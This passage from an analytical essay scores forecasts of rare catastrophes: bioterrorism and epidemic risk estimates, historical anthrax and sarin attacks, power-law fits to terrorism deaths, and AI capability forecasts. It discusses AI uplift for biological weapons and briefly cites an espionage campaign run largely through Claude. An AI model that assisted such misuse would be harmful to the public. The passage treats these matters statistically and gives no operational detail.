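The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Suppose these are two rival claims about a constant yearly risk. A quiet year has a 99.7% chance of happening under the lower figure and a 98.5% chance under the higher one. Each quiet year therefore favours the lower figure by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012 to 1. These ratios multiply, so the number of quiet years needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is

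*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 2.996/0.01211 ≈ 247

Fifty quiet years would favour the lower figure by only 1.8 to 1, but a single year with an epidemic would favour the higher figure by 0.015/0.003, or 5 to 1. It would take about 133 quiet years to cancel that out. The full 247 quiet years might never happen even if the lower figure of 0.3% a year were right, because the chance of at least one epidemic in that time would be 52%.

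With evidence this lopsided, counting or excluding a single event can change the estimated rate a lot. The survey's question covered laboratory leaks as well as attacks, so whether the record already contains an event depends on whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory or came from animals, which is still in dispute.

The calculations above assume a constant rate, which is a poor assumption here. The 1.5% applies only once AI has matched the virologists, which happened in April 2025. Quiet years before then are evidence about the 0.3% but provide almost no evidence about the 1.5%. If the rate can change, 50 quiet years limit only the sum of the 50 yearly risks, which may be spread unevenly. For example, a risk of 0.1% for 49 years followed by 20% in the fiftieth would still produce a quiet record about three times in four. If AI changed the risk so much that only the latest year is relevant,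 the upper bound is based on one quiet year and is 95%.

### Which cases count

The other way to estimate the rate is to find past attacks that seem similar enough. *Rare Events* (2009), by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, describes the two best-known cases of bioterrorism, both of which involved anthrax.

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members. Its anthrax attack near Tokyo in June 1993 failed because the cult had mistakenly used a harmless strain. Two years later it released sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring thousands.

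In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to targets in the eastern United States. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the letters killed five people and infected 17 others. JASON gives seven deaths, but five is the accepted figure. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. JASON calls the sender a government employee and notes that the letters might not count as bioterrorism, since no terrorist group sent them.

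There have been other small attacks, but these two are enough to show how much the choice of reference class matters. Over the 50 years from 1976 to 2025 they give:

| Reference class | Cases | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attacks attempted | 2 | 4% |
| Anthrax attacks that killed someone | 1 | 2% |
| Anthrax attacks by terrorist groups that killed someone | 0 | below about 6% |
| Attacks that started an epidemic | 0 | below about 6% |

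(The 6% is an upper bound and the other figures are observed rates. The corresponding upper bound for one case in 50 years is about 9%.)

The estimated rate also depends on the period chosen. Counting from 1993 raises the rate of attempts from 4% to 6%, but the only reason to start in 1993 is that Aum attacked that year, and starting the count at the first event biases the rate upwards.

Neither case closely resembles the attacks that AI forecasters worry about. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so even a perfectly executed anthrax attack would not start an epidemic. The usual concern about AI is that it will help people who lack skills and equipment, but Aum had money and scientists, and the sender of the letters had expertise and a laboratory. No novice in this record killed anyone with a pathogen. That could mean novices can't do it, or that hardly any have tried.

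*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly finds that there have been few deliberate biological attacks, and that they differ widely in who carried them out and how. It puts the base rate of successful, sophisticated attacks at "effectively zero in the modern era." Analysts can use past cases to estimate how often cyber attackers succeed at a particular step, but not how often a hypothetical biological attacker would succeed if they tried.

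Righetti tries to avoid the problem by breaking the estimate into parts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, he considers epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups, which excludes both Aum and the anthrax letters. He estimates how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus and avoid being stopped, how many would try, and how often an attempt would become an epidemic. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.15%, which rises to 1.0% if AI can teach laboratory skills and help with planning.

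The 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accuracy) gave similar medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. This was expert review, although Righetti describes it as validation. His approach still has an advantage over a single overall guess because some of its parts could be checked.

### What failed attempts add

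The number of attempts is one part of the estimate that could be checked. Righetti assumes that about 20% of attempts by people able to make a virus would become epidemics. Dividing his yearly risks by 20% gives roughly one such attempt every 130 years without AI and one every 20 years with it. It would take about 350 years without an epidemic to favour his lower figure over his higher one by 20 to 1, but only about 68 years without an attempt if we could count every attempt.

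That is still a long time, but a forecast of frequent attempts could be shown to be wrong much sooner. If someone predicted one serious attempt a year, five years without any would be strong evidence against the forecast, since at a steady rate of one a year that would happen less than 1% of the time.

This method depends on someone noticing the attempts. If half of them fail unnoticed, the 68 years become about 140. Police and intelligence agencies may also keep foiled plots secret, and some groups exaggerate, as in JASON's example of Iraq under Saddam Hussein. JASON warns that such distortions could prevent any meaningful extrapolation from small events to large ones.

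Past failures are less informative about the chance that an attack will succeed. Neither Aum's anthrax attack nor the anthrax letters killed more than five people. But if all we know is that two attempts out of two fell short of mass casualties, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 78%. We can learn more from why an attack failed than from the number of failures. JASON says that Aum's attack failed only because of the strain, which would mean it came very close to succeeding. That may be too strong, because with a different strain the attack might still have failed for another reason.

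A failed attempt can still be good evidence of intent. Aum's anthrax attack hurt nobody, but it showed that a group with money and scientists wanted to kill large numbers of people, and two years later the group attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. A count of only successful biological attacks would have missed this warning. JASON recommends collecting data on hoaxes, threats and attempts to obtain restricted materials, and testing whether they rise and fall with actual attacks. If they do, they could serve as an early indicator. Otherwise, adding them to the count would enlarge the sample without making it more useful.

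### Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones

Only a small share of terrorist attacks are biological, and most terrorist attacks kill few people. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses the frequent small attacks to estimate how likely an attack on the scale of 9/11 had been.

"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" starts with 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007. It removes the September 11 attack on New York, which the database lists as a single event with 2,749 deaths. The largest remaining event is a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. The paper then fits a curve to the attacks with at least ten deaths and uses it to estimate the chance of an attack that kills 2,749 or more.

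Their main curve is a power law. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least *x* is

(*x*/10)^(−1.4)

so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. For *x* = 2,749, the share is 0.000385, or one in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so we would expect 994 × 0.000385 = 0.38 attacks on the scale of 9/11 over the period. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

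This treats the curve as known exactly, which it isn't. Clauset and Woodard therefore drew 10,000 random samples from the data, with replacement, and refitted the curve to each. They also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which eventually fall faster than a power law and so give enormous attacks a lower probability.

| Curve | Chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
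|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data could not distinguish between the three types of curve, so the paper reports a range of central estimates from 11% to 35%, with intervals running from 6% to 67%. Still, all three support the main conclusion that the earlier pattern of attacks did not make 9/11 practically impossible.

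The result also depends on which attacks are used to fit the curve. With only attacks in developed countries, the chance is 3% if the curve can start at any attack size and 23% if it has to start at ten deaths. Data from a second terrorism database gives 53% for the whole world.

The method makes two strong assumptions: that the process stays the same over time, and that a single process produces both small and large attacks, so that 9/11 was a much bigger version of a bombing that kills ten people. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to expect this to hold in detail, but they argue that local differences average out across the world. They also tested the method on artificial data produced by a single process. It recovered the true probabilities well, but this doesn't show that real terrorist attacks come from a single process.

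Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depends heavily on the first assumption. If attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 was between 19% and 46%, depending on the curve. At 400 a year it was 4% to 12%, and at 10,000 a year it was 64% to 94%.

One decade is also too short to show which curve is right. If there are 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without such an attack would favour the log-normal curve over the power law by only 1.5 to 1, and a decade with one would favour the power law by 2.4 to 1.

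### JASON's objection

JASON had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2009, when the Department of Defense asked whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. The panel argued that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that hasn't occurred, because there is no outcome to compare it with. Even if the model were correct, we would find out only when the attack it was meant to help prevent had happened. People, unlike earthquakes, also adapt to defences, so old data can mislead. The panel concluded that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon", though that doesn't settle whether governments should ever act on unvalidated numbers.

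Aftergood (2009) begins his summary, *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, by saying that attempts to predict attacks on the scale of 9/11 should be discouraged. But the panel accepted that if rare attacks are related to more frequent ones, a model can be tested on the frequent ones. Similarly, seismologists can't predict when a particular earthquake will strike, but they can use the number of small earthquakes to help estimate the risk of large ones, because each step up in magnitude is about ten times rarer. JASON asked for a model that predicts small events well, states how their frequency relates to that of large ones, and gives reasons to think that the same process produces both.

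The calculations above support the panel's main argument. Distinguishing a yearly chance of 0.3% from one of 1.5% would take 247 years without an attack, so waiting is not a practical way to validate either figure. But the argument is too sweeping, because a record without attacks can refute a forecast that is much too high. If a model gives a 30% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, the chance of ten years without one is less than 3%, so we could reject the model without seeing an attack. Having seen an event once helps only a little, since estimates of how likely 9/11 was still differ threefold.

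The closest thing to a backtest of such estimates comes from Clauset and Woodard, who fitted a power law to the death tolls of terrorist attacks using only data from before 1998, nearly all of it from international attacks. The fit gave a 48% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11 between 1968 and 2007, so an analyst in 1998 could have used the method to warn that such an attack was quite likely. This is encouraging, but it is a single outcome, and the researchers knew about 9/11 when they designed the test.

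JASON also used this method, with an earlier fit by Clauset and colleagues, and estimated a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 within ten years. Clauset and Woodard found small errors in the panel's inputs and showed that its curve predicted too few attacks with ten or more deaths. But the gap between 7% and their own estimate of 19% to 46% comes mainly from the assumed number of deadly attacks per year. JASON assumed 240, the average since 1968, while Clauset and Woodard assumed 2,000, the level in 2007. Using 2,000 in JASON's formula raises its estimate from 7% to 43%. The annual number of deadly attacks was therefore the most important input, and anyone can check it after a year or two.

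The assumption that a single process produces all attacks is weak for biological attacks. Clauset and Woodard estimate a 2.3% chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 9/11 over the 40 years, with an interval from 0% to 8.5%. They based this estimate on attacks whose deaths were mostly limited to people who were exposed directly, but the death toll in an epidemic depends mainly on how the disease spreads after the attack. JASON similarly argues that nuclear terrorism could be far more likely than the curve implies, because the data contain no examples of it.

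Extending the power law to attacks that kill 100,000 people implies about 0.0025 such attacks in 40 years, or a yearly risk of roughly 0.006%. The surveyed experts' estimate of 0.3% is about 50 times higher, partly because they also counted laboratory accidents. The rest of the gap could mean that the experts were much too pessimistic, or that a record of mostly bombings and shootings is the wrong reference class for an epidemic.

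## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes are known

Nobody will know for a long time whether the experts or the power law predicted epidemics more accurately. But experts have been predicting terrorist attacks for decades and AI progress for several years, and the deadlines for many of those predictions have passed.

### How to score an old forecast

Scoring should start from a forecast's original wording, because forecasts change as people repeat them. In 2005 Richard Lugar, a US senator, published a survey asking experts how likely a nuclear attack was "somewhere in the world" within ten years. The appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) lists later citations of the survey, some of which misstate what the experts forecast. One academic paper gave the answer as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.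 A headline reported a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, but the 70% also covered chemical, biological and radiological attacks. A blog post reported a 30% to 40% *increase* in the likelihood of attacks.

The next step is to settle the outcome, preferably from a source with no stake in the answer. Some outcomes stay disputed, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a rule for these cases from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a large forecasting exercise held in 2022. If a pathogen kills at least 1,000 people and nobody can establish its origin, a panel of experts estimates the chance that it escaped from a laboratory. An estimate of 30% counts as 0.3 of an event. This is better than leaving the dispute unresolved, but it makes the outcome partly a matter of expert opinion.

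A forecast's score also needs to be compared with a baseline's score. The simplest baselines are forecasts that nothing will change, that the current trend will continue, or that events will keep happening at their past rate. The baseline may use only data that the forecaster could have had at the time.

Finally, allow for questions that rise and fall together. If *n* questions have misses with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

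*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

unrelated questions. Twenty benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Forecasts of the same event over five and ten years overlap even more directly, since ten years without an attack guarantee that the first five were quiet too.

### The Lugar survey

Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reports the answers of 85 security experts, out of 132 he had approached. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and he warned that this was not a scientific poll. The experts gave these probabilities:

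| Attack | Within five years: median (average) | Within ten years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

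None of these attacks happened, according to a review of the survey by Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024). The chemical question is the least clear-cut. Insurgents in Iraq set off trucks loaded with chlorine in 2006 and 2007, but most of the victims died from the explosions. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian government, and Lugar had asked about terrorists. Someone who read "terrorist" loosely could score the chemical question as a yes.

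Because no attacks occurred, each forecast's Brier score is the square of its probability, so any low forecast scores well. The ten-year medians score 0.066 on average, which is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question but worse than the 0.0025 from answering 5% to all four.

A fairer baseline for the nuclear question uses the 59 years from 1946 to 2004, which had no nuclear attacks. The simple estimate for zero events, 2/(5*n*), gives a yearly risk of about 0.7%, or 6.6% over ten years. Its Brier score is 0.004, compared with 0.04 for the median expert. If we start in 1945 instead, one year in 60 had an attack, and the ten-year baseline rises to 15%. The median expert's forecast was above both baselines, but not far above the second.

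So were the experts wrong? Suppose the ten-year medians were exactly right and the four types of attack were unrelated. The chance of a decade with none of them would be

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 33%

If the risks tend to rise and fall together, as Lugar thought, the chance of avoiding all four is even higher. Since that chance is at least one in three under the forecasts, a decade without any of them counts only slightly against the forecasts. It counts more against the averages, which put the chance at 20%.

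Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly, concluding that they did no better than a coin flip. They turn the experts' average five-year answers into attack rates, and calculate that at those rates fifteen years without a given type of attack had a probability of between 44% and 61%. Those percentages show that fifteen years without an attack would be unsurprising if the experts were right, but they don't measure the experts' accuracy. Two of the ten-year entries in the same table also don't follow from the stated method, which gives a 74% chance of no chemical attack and a 67% chance of no dirty bomb, instead of 82% for both. The study also treats 0% as the correct answer, which between 1% and 5% of experts gave, and so counts any expression of uncertainty as an error.

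A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk made a related mistake before the first deadline. It said 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. But if a 10% forecast is valid, there will be no attack nine times out of ten.

The event did not happen within the decade, but this refutes only the most extreme answers. Four of the 79 experts who answered the ten-year nuclear question gave a probability of 100%, and they were wrong under any interpretation. Others may not have meant their numbers literally. Booker and colleagues found that 12% of all answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. Many people seem to have answered 50%, and some of them may have meant "I don't know". Such answers raise the average, which is a reason to prefer the median here.

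The survey's most quoted figures, a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten, are harder to score because Lugar didn't explain them. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them. Combining the four medians as if the attacks were unrelated gives 48% and 67%, close enough to suggest that Lugar may have used this method, although he wrote that nobody could calculate the combined risk this way.

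The same experts did clearly worse on a question that gets less attention. Lugar asked how many more countries would have nuclear weapons in five, ten and twenty years. The median answers were two, four and six. The true number is one at most. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, but had announced in February 2005 that it already had them, so it may not count as new. No other country has joined since. For ten years, 69 of 77 experts predicted at least two new nuclear states, and for twenty years 60 of 63 did. Nearly the whole group was too high, so we don't have to argue about luck as we would with a single rare event. But this is one question asked over three periods, and the experts could all have made the same mistake about how countries behave.

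### "More likely than not" by 2013

In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress to study terrorism and weapons of mass destruction published its report, *World at Risk*. It opens with the forecast that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists will more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

The wording began to change immediately. RFE/RL reported that the commission's chairman, Bob Graham, told journalists a weapon of mass destruction would more likely than not be used somewhere by the end of 2013. He left out both the condition and the word "terrorist". A commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of the warning, also quoted it without the condition. *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, presents the same sentence as an estimate of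 the likelihood of a "successful terrorist nuclear or biological attack", which leaves out chemical weapons.

Whether the forecast came true depends on which version we score and on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction:

| Reading of the forecast | Case that decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist use of any weapon that US criminal law calls a weapon of mass destruction | Boston Marathon bombing, April 2013 | True |
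| Any hostile use of a biological poison | Ricin letters, April and May 2013 | True |
| Use of a weapon of mass destruction by anyone | Sarin attack near Damascus, August 2013 | True |
| Terrorist attack with a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon that kills many people | None | False |

The Boston bombers used pressure cookers, but US law also counts ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using one. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons both cover ricin, a poison from castor beans. Two people separately mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and other officials in 2013, and nobody died. The Cato commentary had criticized the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" as confusing because the weapons it covers differ so much in how many people they kill, and the table supports that criticism. The last reading is the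 most reasonable because the report was plainly not about pressure-cooker bombs or letters that killed nobody, and the forecast failed on that reading.

The condition is harder to score than the ricin. If the predicted event did not happen, the commission could reply that the world had acted decisively, or that its own warning had helped. Anyone scoring a conditional forecast has to decide whether the condition was met as well as whether the event happened, and "decisively and with great urgency" is too vague to measure. The commission's 2010 follow-up repeated the forecast with the same condition.

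Even without these problems, it would be nearly impossible for the forecast to score very badly. If "more likely than not" means 51%, its Brier score is 0.24 if the attack happens and 0.26 if it doesn't. The Cato commentary also objected that the 100-page report never explained where the figure came from.

One commissioner, Graham Allison, had made similar forecasts before. The commentary quotes him in 1995 as expecting nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade unless there was a determined effort to stop it. In 2004 he called a nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not within ten years, "on the current path", and he said the same two years later without shortening the period. No such attack happened. These three misses should count as perhaps two, because the last two forecasts share eight of their ten years and all three share an assumption about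 how easily terrorists could get a bomb. A forecaster who is right to say 50% will miss twice in a row one time in four. We should worry more that he set a later end date without saying what he had learned from the years that had passed.

### Two warnings about AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), was an early forecast of AI misuse, covering technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and more common, make new ones possible, and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

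That list now seems broadly right about the direction. But it contained no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score, and "more effective" was not quantified. The deadline is also unclear. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign run largely through Claude, fits the description well but happened in 2025, more than two years after the five years ended. The report's limit applied to the technology, though, not to when someone would use it, so whether the campaign counts as a success depends on how strictly one reads the forecast. Even a strict reading would require a measure of how many attacks there would have been without AI, which none of the incident records provide.

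The warnings about the 2024 elections had a clearer deadline. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It warned that they might seriously disrupt elections in several countries.

That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. If the forecast was that somebody would use AI to deceive voters, it came true within weeks. If it was that AI fakes would be a large share of election misinformation, the best-known evidence points the other way. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low share, and fact-checkers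 can't review everything. If the forecast was that fakes would change who won, nobody has a reliable way to check.

Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. This was a serious disruption, but the main allegations concerned coordinated accounts and undisclosed promotion. Counting it as a success for warnings about AI fakes would change the forecast after the fact. The forecast can't be scored anyway, because it used the word "might". A scorable version would be something like "a 20% chance that a national court or election authority annuls a result mainly because of AI-generated content by the end of 2025".

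### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Capability forecasts are easier to score, because a test score usually settles them. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters, 80 experts and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known.

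AI did much better than the participants expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
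| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these give average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. That comparison is a little unfair, because anyone who picks out a surprising result after the event will find that it had been given a low probability. The four questions are also closely related. If their misses had a correlation of 0.7, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 unrelated questions. The participants made one large mistake about AI, and the four results don't show how often they make mistakes of that kind.

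The same forecasters overestimated progress in other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

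Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, although the AI results alone would suggest a difference. An average over many subjects can hide a consistent error in one of them, so a good overall record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster on AI.

Individual participants did not beat either of two simple baselines, a rule that nothing would change and a rule that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

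The institute had hoped to use these results to decide whose long-term risk estimates deserve more weight, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. The results therefore don't support giving more weight to either the optimists or the pessimists.

### Later capability forecasts

A later survey suggests that forecasters had caught up with AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most had responded to a newsletter or posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so these were people who already thought AI was moving fast.

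| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

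(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 where it had a result. Some participants saw lower figures, because the survey's organisers updated them several weeks after it opened.)

Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The no-change baseline that outperformed the tournament's participants is too easy to beat when scores rise this quickly, so a comparison should also include a trend baseline.

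The largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to misuse. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on participants' comments: some didn't extend the existing trend, and many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. The second reason concerns what companies would report rather than what their models could do, and a forecast of a published score depends on both.

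The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Because OpenAI decided these outcomes, the forecasts are weak evidence about how much its models would help anyone build a weapon.

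Forecasts of AI's cyber abilities were still too low after that. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling, and it made a new estimate in February 2026. Later models exceeded both estimates.

A doubling time is easy to score once we turn it into a forecast for a date. Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this task length doubles every eight months. After a year, we would expect the best model to complete tasks of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, hours. If it can complete six-hour tasks instead, the task length has doubled every 12/log₂6, or about 4.6, months. But a doubling time describes the past and becomes a forecast only if somebody claims that the trend will continue. It also matters whether one exceptional model beat the trend or several did. The institute's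 two estimates came three months apart and would have shared much of their data, so counting them as two independent failures would be a mistake.

### The 2025 biorisk study

The survey behind the epidemic estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% combines a capability forecast with a harm forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46 experts, including university biologists and researchers from biosecurity think tanks, took part alongside the 22 generalists. Twenty-seven of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of the group had doctorates.

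The 0.3% was the median expert's starting estimate for 2028. The participants then revised their estimates for each of thirteen hypothetical AI evaluation results, assuming that AI had achieved the result by the first quarter of 2026. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Several other results raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

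The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Participants in the study also forecast when AI would reach each result. The median participant expected it to match the virologists after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to test human teams and AI models, and found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the conditions, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

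This part of the forecast can be scored, and it was off by at least five years. The people who ran the survey also helped to establish the outcome, but anyone with the test and the model can repeat the measurement. Some of the error may have come from misjudging the virologists rather than AI, because the researchers tested the human teams only after the survey and participants had to guess how well they would do. Someone could have predicted o3's score exactly and still missed the date by expecting too much of the humans. The best score among five teams also depends on which five teams took part.

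If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the Brier score will be 0.000009 for a forecast of 0.3% and 0.000225 for one of 1.5%. The difference is only about 0.0002 because a year without an epidemic is almost certain under both forecasts. Telling them apart would therefore take some 247 such years.

The conditions make scoring even harder, because nobody can score a forecast if AI never meets its condition. Most of the combinations of capabilities and safeguards that the experts considered will never occur.

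The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect more than the effect of AI doing well on one test. When participants considered AI matching the virologists by early 2026, most were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected. In such a world they might also expect faster progress in planning, automation and everything else relevant to an attack. So o3's result doesn't simply raise the risk to 1.5%, and the participants would have to be asked again to find out what they believe now. When Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results of the 2025 wet-lab trial, most revised their estimate for 2028 slightly downwards.

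The experts underestimated AI in their timing forecasts, but that doesn't establish that they also underestimated the danger, or that their risk figure should be dismissed. The dates reflect their understanding of AI progress, while the risk figure depends mainly on how many people want to cause an epidemic and could carry it through. An expert could be badly wrong about AI progress and still be right about how many such people there are.

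Other groups' forecasts don't settle the question either. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected about 0.19 biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, or roughly 0.7% a year. That is more than twice the later experts' 0.3%, even though the tournament figure excludes laboratory accidents. The median biorisk expert in the same tournament expected none. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, concludes that calibrating such estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem, and that disagreement between expert groups makes even the human baseline uncertain.

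Some forecasts of biological harm can eventually be scored. The tournament's biorisk experts expected 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths each by 2050, counting attacks by both states and others. If attacks occurred independently at that average rate, the chance of none by 2050 would be e^(−3.4), or about 3%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against the experts' forecast. The superforecasters expected two attacks, which implies a 14% chance of none under the same assumptions.

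### Do harm forecasts run high and capability forecasts low?

Together, these cases suggest that experts exaggerate the damage and underestimate what AI systems can do. Incentives may explain the exaggeration. Baxter and colleagues cite a 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article by Carl Bialik, who argued that experts on a danger tend to overstate it because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Politicians who commission forecasts to raise awareness also benefit from alarming results.

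That explains why a bias might exist, but it doesn't show that one does. Any forecast above 0% looks too high when the event doesn't happen. The Lugar survey's median ten-year forecasts add up to 0.95 expected types of attack, and none occurred. A difference of about one is weak evidence that people generally exaggerate such risks. The forecasts of how many countries would get nuclear weapons are better evidence of exaggeration, although they don't cover the damage done with those weapons.

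Selective memory could produce the whole pattern even if every forecaster were perfectly calibrated. If 100 unrelated warnings were each correctly given a 20% chance, we would expect 20 to come true. If commentators later mentioned five of the warnings that came true and 40 of the 80 that didn't, the warnings would seem to have come true 11% of the time. Similarly, if AI beat half of 100 forecasts of benchmark scores, and people retold 30 of those results but only 10 of the others, AI would seem to beat expectations three times out of four.

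Memory could also bias us in the opposite direction, since correct warnings of a disaster tend to become famous. To correct for this, we need complete sets of questions written down before the outcomes were known, including the boring ones, rather than more anecdotes. The Lugar survey is complete in that sense, but people still write about it partly because its numbers look so alarming in hindsight, so it is a poor sample of harm forecasts in general.

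The tournament and the survey that Epoch AI reviewed are better samples of capability forecasts. Forecasters in the tournament clearly underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. In the survey, AI beat the median forecast on four of five benchmarks, but only slightly on two of those four. Forecasts of AI's wider effects erred in both directions. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

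Capability forecasts from 2022 were too low, and selective memory can't explain that, because the questions were fixed in advance. By 2025, people who followed AI closely had closed much of the gap between forecasts and outcomes, except in cybersecurity. There is no comparable set of questions about harms common enough to test forecasts against. The fact that past harm forecasts were too high therefore justifies only a modest discount to new ones. Only as an illustration, Booker and colleagues combined the Lugar experts' answers with the subsequent years without a nuclear attack, which lowered the ten-year chance of an attack from 29.2% to 23.2%.

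## Testing uplift in controlled trials

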